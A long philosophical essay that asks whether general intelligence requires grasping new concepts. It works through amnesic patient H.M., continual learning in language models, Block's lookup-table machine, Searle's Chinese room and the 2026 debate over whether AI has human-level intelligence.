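If the criterion is a necessary condition, every general intelligence must be able to grasp new concepts and use them to solve novel problems. A single general intelligence that can't would refute that claim. The best human candidates are people with severe amnesia, some of whom can follow a conversation but forget it within minutes.

### A man who could not learn "quotidian"

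In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old American with severe epilepsy. Scoville removed tissue from both sides of the brain, including about half of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of facts and events. The rest probably no longer worked, because Scoville had also removed the area that supplies it with information. Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., formed almost no new memories of this kind before his death in 2008.

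His intelligence seemed intact. In 1955 he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test but only 67 on a memory test, both with an average of 100. Corkin (2013) draws the same contrast in *The Nature of Amnesia*.

In *The impaired learning of semantic knowledge following bilateral medial temporal-lobe resection*, Gabrieli, Cohen and Corkin (1988) tried to teach H.M. eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". He and seven healthy people read each word and its definition aloud and were then tested repeatedly. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) reports that the healthy participants needed 7.3 trials on average to learn the words and could then use them in new sentences. H.M. had learned none of the words after 20 trials, when the researchers gave up. They estimated that he would have needed 335 trials.

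He did pick up a little from ordinary life. O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004), in *Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia*, tested him in 2002, when he was 76, on people who had become famous since his operation. They read him 35 first names and asked for whatever surname came to mind. He gave the famous person's surname for 12 of them, such as Castro for Fidel. The next day they added a description of each person, and he got 23. If he had only heard "Fidel" and "Castro" together many times, the descriptions should not have helped.

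In a second test, he had to pick the famous name from pairs in which the other name came from a telephone book. He chose correctly about 87 per cent of the time for the newer celebrities, close to the 94 per cent scored by eleven people of similar age and education. But he could give an identifying fact for only 12 of them. He knew that Lee Harvey Oswald had assassinated a president, and he called the astronaut John Glenn "the first rocketeer", but he thought Yoko Ono was a man. On average, he gave about half as many facts per person as the others did. He also knew more about celebrities from the 1960s than from the 1980s, while the others knew more about recent ones, so he had apparently needed years of repetition to learn these facts.

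These figures may be slightly too high. The lists of people who became famous after 1953 include Picasso and Gandhi, and Gandhi died in 1948. John Glenn is better evidence, because he did not orbit the Earth until 1962. Duff and colleagues also point out that because early reports described no learning at all, later researchers could treat any learning as remarkable, even when it was far below normal.

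Another patient, E.P., had more extensive damage. After at least 32 sessions he had learned some three-word sentences, though not as well as healthy people did in two sessions. He could not use what he had learned when the experimenters replaced a word with a synonym, so he seems to have acquired little more than strings of words. H.M., by contrast, had slowly acquired some usable knowledge about a few celebrities, which he could retrieve however the question was worded, and from pictures as well as names.

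### Grasping a concept without keeping it

None of these experiments tested whether H.M. could understand a new concept while its definition was in front of him. If someone had handed him a card saying that a number is "brindled" when its digits add up to a multiple of 5, he could very likely have worked out whether 299 is brindled. The intelligence test on which he did well includes puzzles that he could not have solved from memory.

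H.M. also solved crosswords every day into his seventies. This is weaker evidence, since crosswords mostly require recalling familiar words. However, in *Puzzling Thoughts for H.M.*, Skotko, Kensinger and colleagues (2004) gave him clues about events after 1953 with answers he had known before then. One clue was the childhood disease that the Salk vaccine treats, and the answer was polio. They concluded that he could acquire new facts, at least temporarily, when he could connect them to something he already knew.

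By then H.M.'s reasoning was not entirely normal. On a test of 30 anagrams he averaged 9.3, compared with 18.8 for a group of regular crossword solvers. The solvers were a few years younger and had more education, and he had taken epilepsy medication for decades, so the gap may have little to do with his amnesia.

It is more reasonable to require that a solver remember a new concept for as long as the problem takes than to require that it remember the concept permanently. Under the stricter requirement, H.M. would have lost his general intelligence because of his surgery, even though he scored above average on an intelligence test afterward. He probably met the weaker requirement for short problems, in which case he is not a counterexample.

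Someone who forgets anything new after ten minutes can learn what a prime is and answer a question about primes. But many problems are out of her reach, even if no single step is too hard. She can't learn calculus from a textbook, for example, because by chapter five she has forgotten the concepts from chapter one. Her capacity is narrower than other people's, although it works just as well on problems she can finish before she forgets.

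H.M. also had 27 years to learn the concepts he used to understand everything else. A child who never retained the meaning of a word could not learn a language, and it is hard to see how she could become generally intelligent in the usual human way. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* (Elward, Limond and colleagues, 2023), however, describes children with developmental amnesia as having poor memory for events but good memory for facts, despite damage to the hippocampus in infancy. Such a child may forget a lesson but still know what the teacher taught. People therefore seem to need to retain what they learn in order to become generally intelligent, even if an adult can lose most of that ability and remain so.

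### A zero for memory

A language model whose weights stay fixed after training is in a similar position. Training gives it an enormous stock of concepts, as H.M.'s first 27 years did for him. After that, it can take in a new concept from a prompt but loses it once the prompt is no longer in its context.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a serious defect. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. A total of 100 would mean AGI.

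| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on all the tests of memory storage, which cover things most people do without effort, such as naming someone they met yesterday, recalling the plot of a film from last weekend, or laying out a balance sheet in a format agreed earlier in the week.

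On-the-spot reasoning, which corresponds to fluid intelligence, is the ability closest to the criterion. Its score rose from 0 to 7 points, while the score for memory storage stayed at 0. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on a test that requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". So a model can get much better at dealing with new problems without getting any better at keeping what it learns. These two abilities were also separable in H.M.

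Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI without continual learning suffers from a kind of "amnesia" and must relearn the context in every interaction. Developers compensate by putting large amounts of text into the prompt or having the model search a database. The researchers call these workarounds "contortions" because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. They argue that long prompts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights based on its experience.

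### Does a general intelligence have to keep learning?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks the scoring is too lenient. A system that scored 90 per cent on speed and zero on storage would still get 9 points for speed. He doubts that a system can be generally intelligent if it cannot retain new information between sessions.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes low scores count for more by changing how scores are averaged. One of its alternatives to the ordinary average is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. On memory retrieval, GPT-5 scores 67 per cent for fluency and zero for avoiding made-up answers. The ordinary average is 33.5 per cent, but the geometric mean is close to zero.

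Because GPT-5 scores zero for storage, the geometric mean of its ten scores is also zero. A single point for storage would raise the geometric mean to about 49 per cent, but the ordinary total only from 57 to 58. The geometric mean is a sensible choice if a general intelligence needs all ten abilities. Since that claim is in dispute, the low result can't be used to support it.

In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for continual learning by pointing to how people acquire skills. He imagines a saxophone teacher who lets a student try once, sends her away at her first mistake and gives written advice to the next student. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel thinks present models are in much the same position because they can't build up experience of a job as an employee does. This is a good reason to expect them to be less useful than their test scores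 suggest. It bears less directly on the criterion, because playing the saxophone depends on practice in a way that understanding the definition of a prime does not.

The case of H.M. is the best argument against requiring this capacity. He would have lost nearly all of the ten points for storage, so by this definition he would not have matched a well-educated adult. That may be true, but few people would conclude that he had no general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to describe an AI with all the abilities of a highly proficient person. Many generally intelligent people would score below 100 for reasons unrelated to memory.

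H.M.'s intelligence test score came from his answers, and anyone with the same answers would have received the same marks. This counts against the objection that we call him generally intelligent only because he was human. The comparison with a model is still imperfect. H.M. could learn a few things through years of repetition, while a model's weights stay fixed. But a model can work with a whole book in its prompt, and H.M. would have forgotten the first page before he reached the end.

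Current systems partly make up for this by saving text. Commercial assistants store notes about their users and add them to later prompts. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 with harnesses that carried its notes or reasoning from one move to the next. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a man's memory if he always carries it and relies on it without hesitation. By that standard, a model that writes and consults its own notes has some ability to retain concepts, even though its weights stay fixed.

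A model that relies on notes has the same problem as Clark and Chalmers's man, who has to realise that he should look something up and then find the right page. Most of Gick and Holyoak's students remembered the fortress story but did not connect it with the tumour problem. Similarly, a saved definition is useless to a model if nothing in the new problem prompts the model to retrieve it. Changing the weights might make a concept easier to retrieve, but it would not guarantee that the model used the concept at the right moment.

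Continual learning therefore does not seem necessary for general intelligence, but a system without it can solve only problems whose new concepts fit into its prompt and its notes. As prompts get longer and notes get better, such a system can solve more problems, and the dispute matters less in practice.

### A machine with a fixed stock of concepts

H.M. and language models can at least take in a new concept for a while. We can imagine a machine that can't do even that. Its makers have given it far more concepts than any person has, including every concept it will ever need, and great skill in using them. It can diagnose every known disease, draft a contract under the law of any country and play every published game.

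A system with a fixed set of basic concepts can still comprehend new concepts if it can combine the ones it has, because new combinations of old concepts count as new. Such a system will understand "brindled" by combining the concepts of digits, addition and multiples. Fodor thought that people also have a fixed set of basic concepts.

If the machine can't combine concepts, it must already store every concept it will need. No physical machine could store every concept people might ask about, because ten yes-or-no properties alone allow 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine therefore succeeds only because nobody asks about a concept it lacks, so its makers must have either foreseen every question or been very lucky.

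Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, would still credit it with a great deal of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Legg and Hutter's definition is similar, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single measure of intelligence would be arbitrary, because there are too many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to list or weight them. They also argue that crystallized and fluid intelligence both contribute, but that there is no objective way to weigh one against the other.

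GPT-5's total score can depend heavily on the weights. It is 57 with equal weights, about 32 if memory storage counts for half of the total and the other nine abilities share the rest equally, and about 63 if storage counts for nothing. There are reasons to favor each of these weightings.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat general intelligence as a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, with no definite threshold. They point out that people, too, succeed only in a narrow range of conditions. We are helpless in the deep sea and can't detect electric fields in water, and it would be unfair to hold this against us. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman at some things and makes mistakes that hardly any person would make. Such a mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that people lack it.

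The fixed machine, however, can't take in any new concept, so it will fail wherever the rules have changed in a way its makers did not foresee. There are many such environments, and they have little else in common. So even by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, this limitation makes the machine's intelligence considerably less general.

General intelligence could have necessary conditions even if it has no threshold, because vague terms can have them. Nobody can say exactly how many books make a library, yet a building with no books isn't one. Similarly, someone could accept everything Chilson and Schwitzgebel say about degrees and still hold that a system with no capacity for new concepts clearly isn't generally intelligent.

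People who define intelligence by learning hold that every general intelligence must have this capacity. For Wang, a machine that had an enormous range of skills but couldn't learn would have no intelligence. Chollet would credit the intelligence to the people who built the machine, as he did with a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite his definition as related to their own, but he would have to disagree with them about this machine.

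The two sides agree about what the machine can do, so their dispute is partly about what "general intelligence" means. Defining it by learning is more useful for predicting how the machine will perform next year. If a new disease appears, or a government rewrites its tax law, a doctor or lawyer with a tenth of the machine's knowledge will soon overtake it in that field. Defining it by success is good enough for someone who only wants a diagnosis today. The machine is a convincing counterexample only if general intelligence is defined by success and the machine is in a world where nothing unforeseen ever happens.

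### Concepts that people may be unable to form

Between this machine and a mind that can grasp everything, there are minds that can grasp some new concepts but not others. The criterion does not specify how many new concepts a general intelligence must be able to grasp.

The physicist David Deutsch sets the highest possible standard. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone could understand. He draws on the theory of computation, which holds that any general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run every program that another can. He reasons that if a brain can also carry out any computation, a superior mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, both of which we can increase with paper and machines.

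The forum participant who defined general intelligence as the ability to add and use new concepts took a similar view. He argued that the world works by mechanisms, so a mind that can work out mechanisms one at a time should eventually be able to understand anything. He also suspected that the ability is all or nothing, because a system either can construct a description of any possible environment or can't.

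His opponent replied that ordinary computers crossed that threshold decades ago. Programmers have since combined them with many planning methods, including some that can in theory consider every possible model of the world, without producing a general intelligence. Apparently, a machine that can run any program can still be far from having the right one. This reply also weakens Deutsch's argument. A clerk could carry out a chess program by hand, one instruction at a time, without understanding why a move sacrifices a rook. If understanding takes more than following steps, a system that can follow any steps may still be unable to understand some things.

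People can still reason far beyond what they can picture. Nobody can visualise the 16-dimensional space the opponent mentioned, but a student can work out that a 16-dimensional cube has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 corners and that its longest diagonal is four times as long as its edge, because √16 = 4. She can explain both results and apply the method to 25 dimensions. By Hills's standards, she understands a good deal about such cubes.

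The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that human understanding still has limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's mind is closed to things that we can grasp. Since our brains also evolved, he sees no reason why we should be an exception.

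McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that we cannot form a concept of that property. Introspection makes us aware of our experiences but not of the brain, and examining the brain shows us cells and their activity but no experiences, so we don't perceive the property either way. He argues that we also cannot infer it from what we perceive, because explaining physical observations never requires more than physical concepts.

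The last step of McGinn's argument is the most doubtful. Physicists had to introduce concepts, such as the electromagnetic field, that were unlike anything they could observe, and it is hard to rule out in advance that a theory of the brain will need equally unfamiliar ones. The comparison with animals is also weaker than it looks. A monkey does not know that it lacks a theory of electrons, whereas people can state the problem of consciousness, reject bad answers and describe what a good one would have to explain. McGinn could reply that being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer. Even so, his argument shows only that human minds may be closed to some concepts.

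The criterion should not depend on whether McGinn is right. If it required a general intelligence to grasp every concept that any mind could grasp, and McGinn were right, no human would be generally intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel presume that apes have general intelligence too, which would call for a much lower standard. The criterion need only require that a system can grasp new concepts in many unrelated fields. The number of fields is a matter of choice, and people who set it differently will disagree about whether some animals and machines qualify.

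Deutsch's position also makes retention more important than it first appeared. A general-purpose computer can run every program only if it never runs out of memory, and a person can follow an explanation of any length only if she can store the earlier steps somewhere. H.M. could not have understood a proof that takes a week to read using only his own memory, but he might have with pencil, paper and a good index.

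## Whether having the capacity is enough

Long before Deutsch, René Descartes, in *Discourse on the method* (1637), used the breadth of human understanding as a test of whether something understands at all. He imagined machines built to look and act like people, and proposed exposing them by talking to them or giving them varied tasks. A craftsman could make a machine that cries out when touched in one place and asks what you want when touched in another, but it could never reply fittingly to whatever people said, as even the dullest person can. A machine might also do some tasks better than any of us, as a clock keeps time better, but it would fail at others and so reveal that it did not act from knowledge.

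Descartes argued that reason is a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. In his view, life presents too many situations for any machine to have enough arrangements, so anything that acts appropriately in all of them must have reason.

Descartes' argument is an early case for breadth being sufficient for understanding, and it has two gaps. First, he did not consider a single general mechanism, such as a computer that can run any program, so breadth does not show that a thing is more than a machine. Second, he claimed only that it was impossible in practice to build enough separate arrangements. A philosopher later asked what would follow if someone built them all.

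### A machine that contains every conversation

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass without thinking.

Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence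 of a toaster".

One could object that people program every computer, so by this reasoning no computer could be intelligent. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents helped to produce it. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that same conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant moves are no evidence of his own skill at chess.

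The table would be no more intelligent if it had arisen by accident, with no programmers to copy. In Block's view, its real defect is that it only finds a match and reads out the next line.

### How large the table would be

Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

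(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

The programmers can save a lot of space by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The judge contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, so the tree needs about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. If each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms could store one reply, the programmers would run out of atoms at the judge's sixth remark, which requires 10⁹⁰ replies. To store all 50 exchanges, they would have to limit the judge to about 40 possible remarks per turn. The full tree would be even larger, because the judge can also type nonsense, and the machine needs a sensible reply to that too.

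The table's size does not affect Block's main argument, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defines a fever as a high thermometer reading, we can refute the definition by pointing out that the thermometer could be in a cup of hot tea, even if this has never happened. Likewise, if intelligence simply is the capacity to give sensible replies, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, yet the table is a logically possible thing that does. It may be physically impossible, because the laws of physics limit how much information fits into a space, but those laws are not part of what we mean by intelligence.

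An examiner testing a real machine, though, can rule out a lookup table. Shieber (2006) argues that the Turing test survives Block's objection if we treat passing it as statistical evidence instead of logical proof, and assume that the machine can physically exist. Even a table that used every atom in the universe would cover at most 10⁸⁰ conversations. If the examiner chose her fifty remarks at random, the chance that the table covered them would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁷⁰. So a machine that answered sensibly would almost certainly be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

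But judges do not choose remarks at random. Most begin with a greeting and move on to familiar subjects, so a much smaller table, combined with a few tricks, might handle much of the conversation. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that played a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. An examiner therefore needs questions that such tricks can't handle. A good way to write them is to invent a concept and ask the machine to use it.

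### Counting what a system has stored

The table does not satisfy the criterion, even though it would correctly answer any question about brindled numbers that fits into an hour. It looks up every answer, so no problem within the hour is novel for it. But anyone who defends the criterion this way has to accept Block's conclusion that whether a system has the capacity depends on how it produces its answers as well as on which answers it gives.

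A measure that accounts for stored knowledge can quantify this. Suppose a program of 10¹² bits could hold the same conversations by working out its replies. The table needs at least one bit for each of its 10⁷⁵⁰ replies, so its skill per stored bit is lower by a factor of at least 10⁷³⁸. Block says the whole point of the machine is to replace intelligence with memory, and this measure gives a lower score to a system that needs more memory for the same skill.

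Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency also excludes the table, but for a different reason. His formula would not penalise the table for its size, because it counts priors only up to the length of the shortest solution. But the table can't learn. If a conversation runs one sentence longer than its programmers planned for, it has no reply, and training can't give it one. It would score zero over a range of tasks that its makers did not foresee.

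### The man in the room

A machine that works out its answers avoids these objections, but some philosophers still deny that it would understand anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. His answers look to the people outside like those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer running the same program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

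This argument is a bigger threat to the criterion than the table is, because the rulebook can be any program, including one that solves novel problems. Suppose someone writes to Searle in Chinese that a number is "brindled" if its digits add up to a multiple of 5, and asks whether 299 is brindled. Searle follows thousands of rules, makes marks on scrap paper and passes out the character for "yes" without knowing that the question was about numbers.

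The best-known response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese. One point in its favor is that if the slip had said "a multiple of 7", the marks on the paper would have been different and the answer would have been "no". Something in the room therefore kept track of the definition, even though the man did not.

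Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and follow it in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that his head would contain two sets of abilities. If you asked him in English what the slip meant, he would say he had no idea, but if you asked in Chinese, you would get a clear explanation. They think his English answer shows only that one set has no access to the other. Searle thought it absurd to say that someone merely following rules had a second understanding.

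Both sides rely heavily on what seems obvious when we picture the scene, which is an unreliable guide. The philosopher William Lycan suggested imagining yourself shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a person's brain. You would see other molecules bouncing about and nothing that looked like an experience. Block accepts that this example changes people's intuitions but thinks one can design cases that avoid the problem. He disagrees with Searle's general conclusion and holds that some systems that manipulate symbols in this way are intelligent, while others are not. He thinks it matters whether the system's inner states cause one another in a pattern that mirrors the causal relations among our mental states.

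### What comprehension adds to correct use

Comprehending a concept adds at least one condition to using it correctly. The system's answers must depend on something in it that represents the concept, and it must use that same representation when it sorts cases, draws conclusions and explains itself. The table doesn't meet this condition. Neither does a solver that reaches the right answer by an unintended rule, as some models did with the grid puzzles. The room might meet it, depending on what is in the rulebook.

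Searle thought this wasn't enough, because the symbols must also mean something to whoever uses them. Part of what he was missing in the room was the ability to connect the Chinese characters for a word like "hamburger" with hamburgers, and a room with no camera can't do that either. But understanding "prime" doesn't require a camera. If a system can define primes, find them, prove things about them and correct its own mistakes, perhaps the only thing it could still lack is the experience of understanding, such as what the woman felt when she solved the problem about three odd primes.

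If comprehension requires that experience, then solving novel problems with new concepts is not enough, and no exam could establish that anybody comprehends anything. But teachers use the word in a weaker sense when they credit a pupil with understanding because of what she can do and how she does it, without asking what it feels like. The criterion requires only this weaker sense, but we still need a way to find out how a machine reaches its answers, and this has become the main point of disagreement about language models.

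### The dispute in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues say that it does. They count a system as generally intelligent if it performs well across many fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning a gold medal at a mathematical olympiad, and revolutionary discovery. They think that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third.

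Chen and colleagues' best argument is that we should judge whether models understand by the same standard we use for people. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. If a colleague solves an unfamiliar problem, explains her solution and notices a mistake in it, we conclude that she understands because nothing else explains her behaviour as well. They say we should conclude the same about a model that does the same things. The rival explanation is that models are "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training text. As Johnson reports it, this explanation implies that models must fail on truly new problems. Every such problem that a model solves is therefore evidence against it.

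The critics reply that the two cases differ. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) says that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. Engineers designed language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour well enough. It is often hard to trace how a model arrived at a particular answer, but Vannacci adds in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer Italian version, that complexity does not make something unknowable in principle. On this view, showing that a model is intelligent would require finding behaviour that its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

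This sets a test that nothing could pass. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person does in terms of her brain cells, we would not conclude that she had never understood anything. Vannacci also confuses the task that engineers set a model with the method the model learned for doing it. A student whose only aim is to pass an exam might understand the subject or might have memorised the answers, and we can't tell which from her aim. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that researchers had built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

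The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection in a comment at Daily Nous. An inference to the best explanation has to use everything we know. In a grocery shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fakes, and that this shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers have trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing to produce text like it, so we should expect the models to sound as if they understand, whether or not they do.

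Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let U be "it understands" and B the behaviour we observe. Suppose that we start out undecided, so that U has a probability of 50 per cent, and that anything that understands would behave this way 90 per cent of the time. Then

P(U | B) = 0.9 / [0.9 + P(B | not U)]

A person with no access to a phone might have a 1 per cent chance of behaving this way without understanding, so the probability that she understands is about 99 per cent. For a model trained on human text, that chance might be 45 per cent, which lowers the probability of understanding to about 67 per cent. The same behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in the model, and reaching this conclusion requires no prejudice against machines. But Chen and colleagues can reply that the 45 per cent must fall as the problems get less like anything in the training text, because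 imitation is a much worse explanation for a proof that nobody had found before than for small talk.

Salvaggio (2026) makes a related complaint in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, that it is circular to judge a system by the tests its engineers used to build it. This is a good objection to using fluent conversation as evidence, since models are trained so heavily on it. It is weaker against a result that engineers could not have trained for because nobody knew it yet.

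Other critics emphasise that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but we would not infer that they could reason about people. The paper also cites a study in which language models and human judges rated the reliability of news sources. The models and the judges often agreed, but when there was little evidence, the people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

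This study shows that agreement between verdicts can hide a difference in process. But the researchers found the difference by examining more behaviour, so the study supports more thorough behavioural tests as much as it supports examining internal processes. A different process is also not necessarily worse. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. To disqualify language models, critics must show that the models' process excludes understanding, as the table's does.

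Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, thinks we already know that AI only imitates intelligence. He compares it to stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however good the conjuror becomes, because it relies on sleight of hand and illusion. He argues that a computer responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings, so better engineering can only produce a better imitation. Feser defines intelligence as the linked abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another, which is close to the criterion.

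Feser's argument against meaning in computers seems to rule out meaning in brains too, because brain cells also respond only to physical things, such as chemicals and voltages. He can avoid this conclusion because he defends a traditional view on which human thought is not wholly physical. Readers who don't share that view have no reason to accept that responding only to physical properties rules out meaning in a machine.

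Part of the dispute may have no answer. The question in *Nature*'s headline was about "human-level intelligence", which *Turing cycles* (2026) calls a grab bag of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. But researchers can investigate the narrower question of whether a particular model has grasped a particular new concept.

### Looking inside

It would be useful to find the part of a model's internal activity that represents a new concept, change it, and see what else changes. Suppose researchers define "brindled" in the usual way and find a pattern that seems to represent "multiple of 5". They alter the pattern to represent "multiple of 4", without changing the prompt or the model's weights. If the model relies on this pattern, it should now reject 19, whose digits add up to 10, and accept 13, whose digits add up to 4.

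It should also change its answer to the harder problem of whether two consecutive numbers can both be brindled. With multiples of 4, the first such pair is 39 and 40, whose digits add up to 12 and 4, instead of 49,999 and 50,000. If a single change altered the model's sorting, explanations and answer to this problem in the way the new definition requires, that would be strong evidence that one representation of the concept was guiding all three, which would favour Chen and colleagues. If the change affected the sorting but the model still gave 49,999 and 50,000, the critics' view would be favoured, because its answers would appear to come from separate sources, perhaps including a memorised puzzle.

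The evidence is mixed. Yukang Yang and colleagues found variable-like representations, which a model wouldn't need if it only parroted its training text, but the models that Michael Lepori and colleagues tested often failed to use what they had encoded. Both studies used simple, artificial tasks. Nobody can yet trace in comparable detail how a leading model finds a long proof, so we can't assume that these findings hold for harder problems.

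Researchers could also get evidence by removing every puzzle about sums of digits from a model's training text and retraining it. If the model still solved the brindled problem, it could not have been recalling a similar one. This would be very expensive with a large model but feasible with a small one. Neither kind of experiment would persuade Feser, who regards the matter as conceptual, or anyone who uses "comprehend" for a conscious experience.

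### Consciousness and moral standing

Meeting or failing the criterion doesn't show whether a system is conscious or whether it matters morally what happens to it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguish sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, from sapience, a group of capacities linked to higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and responding to reasons. Comprehending new concepts and solving novel problems belong with sapience. Neither a newborn baby nor a mouse can learn what a prime number is, but it is wrong to hurt either for no reason because both can suffer. Conversely, a machine might grasp any concept we gave it and feel nothing.
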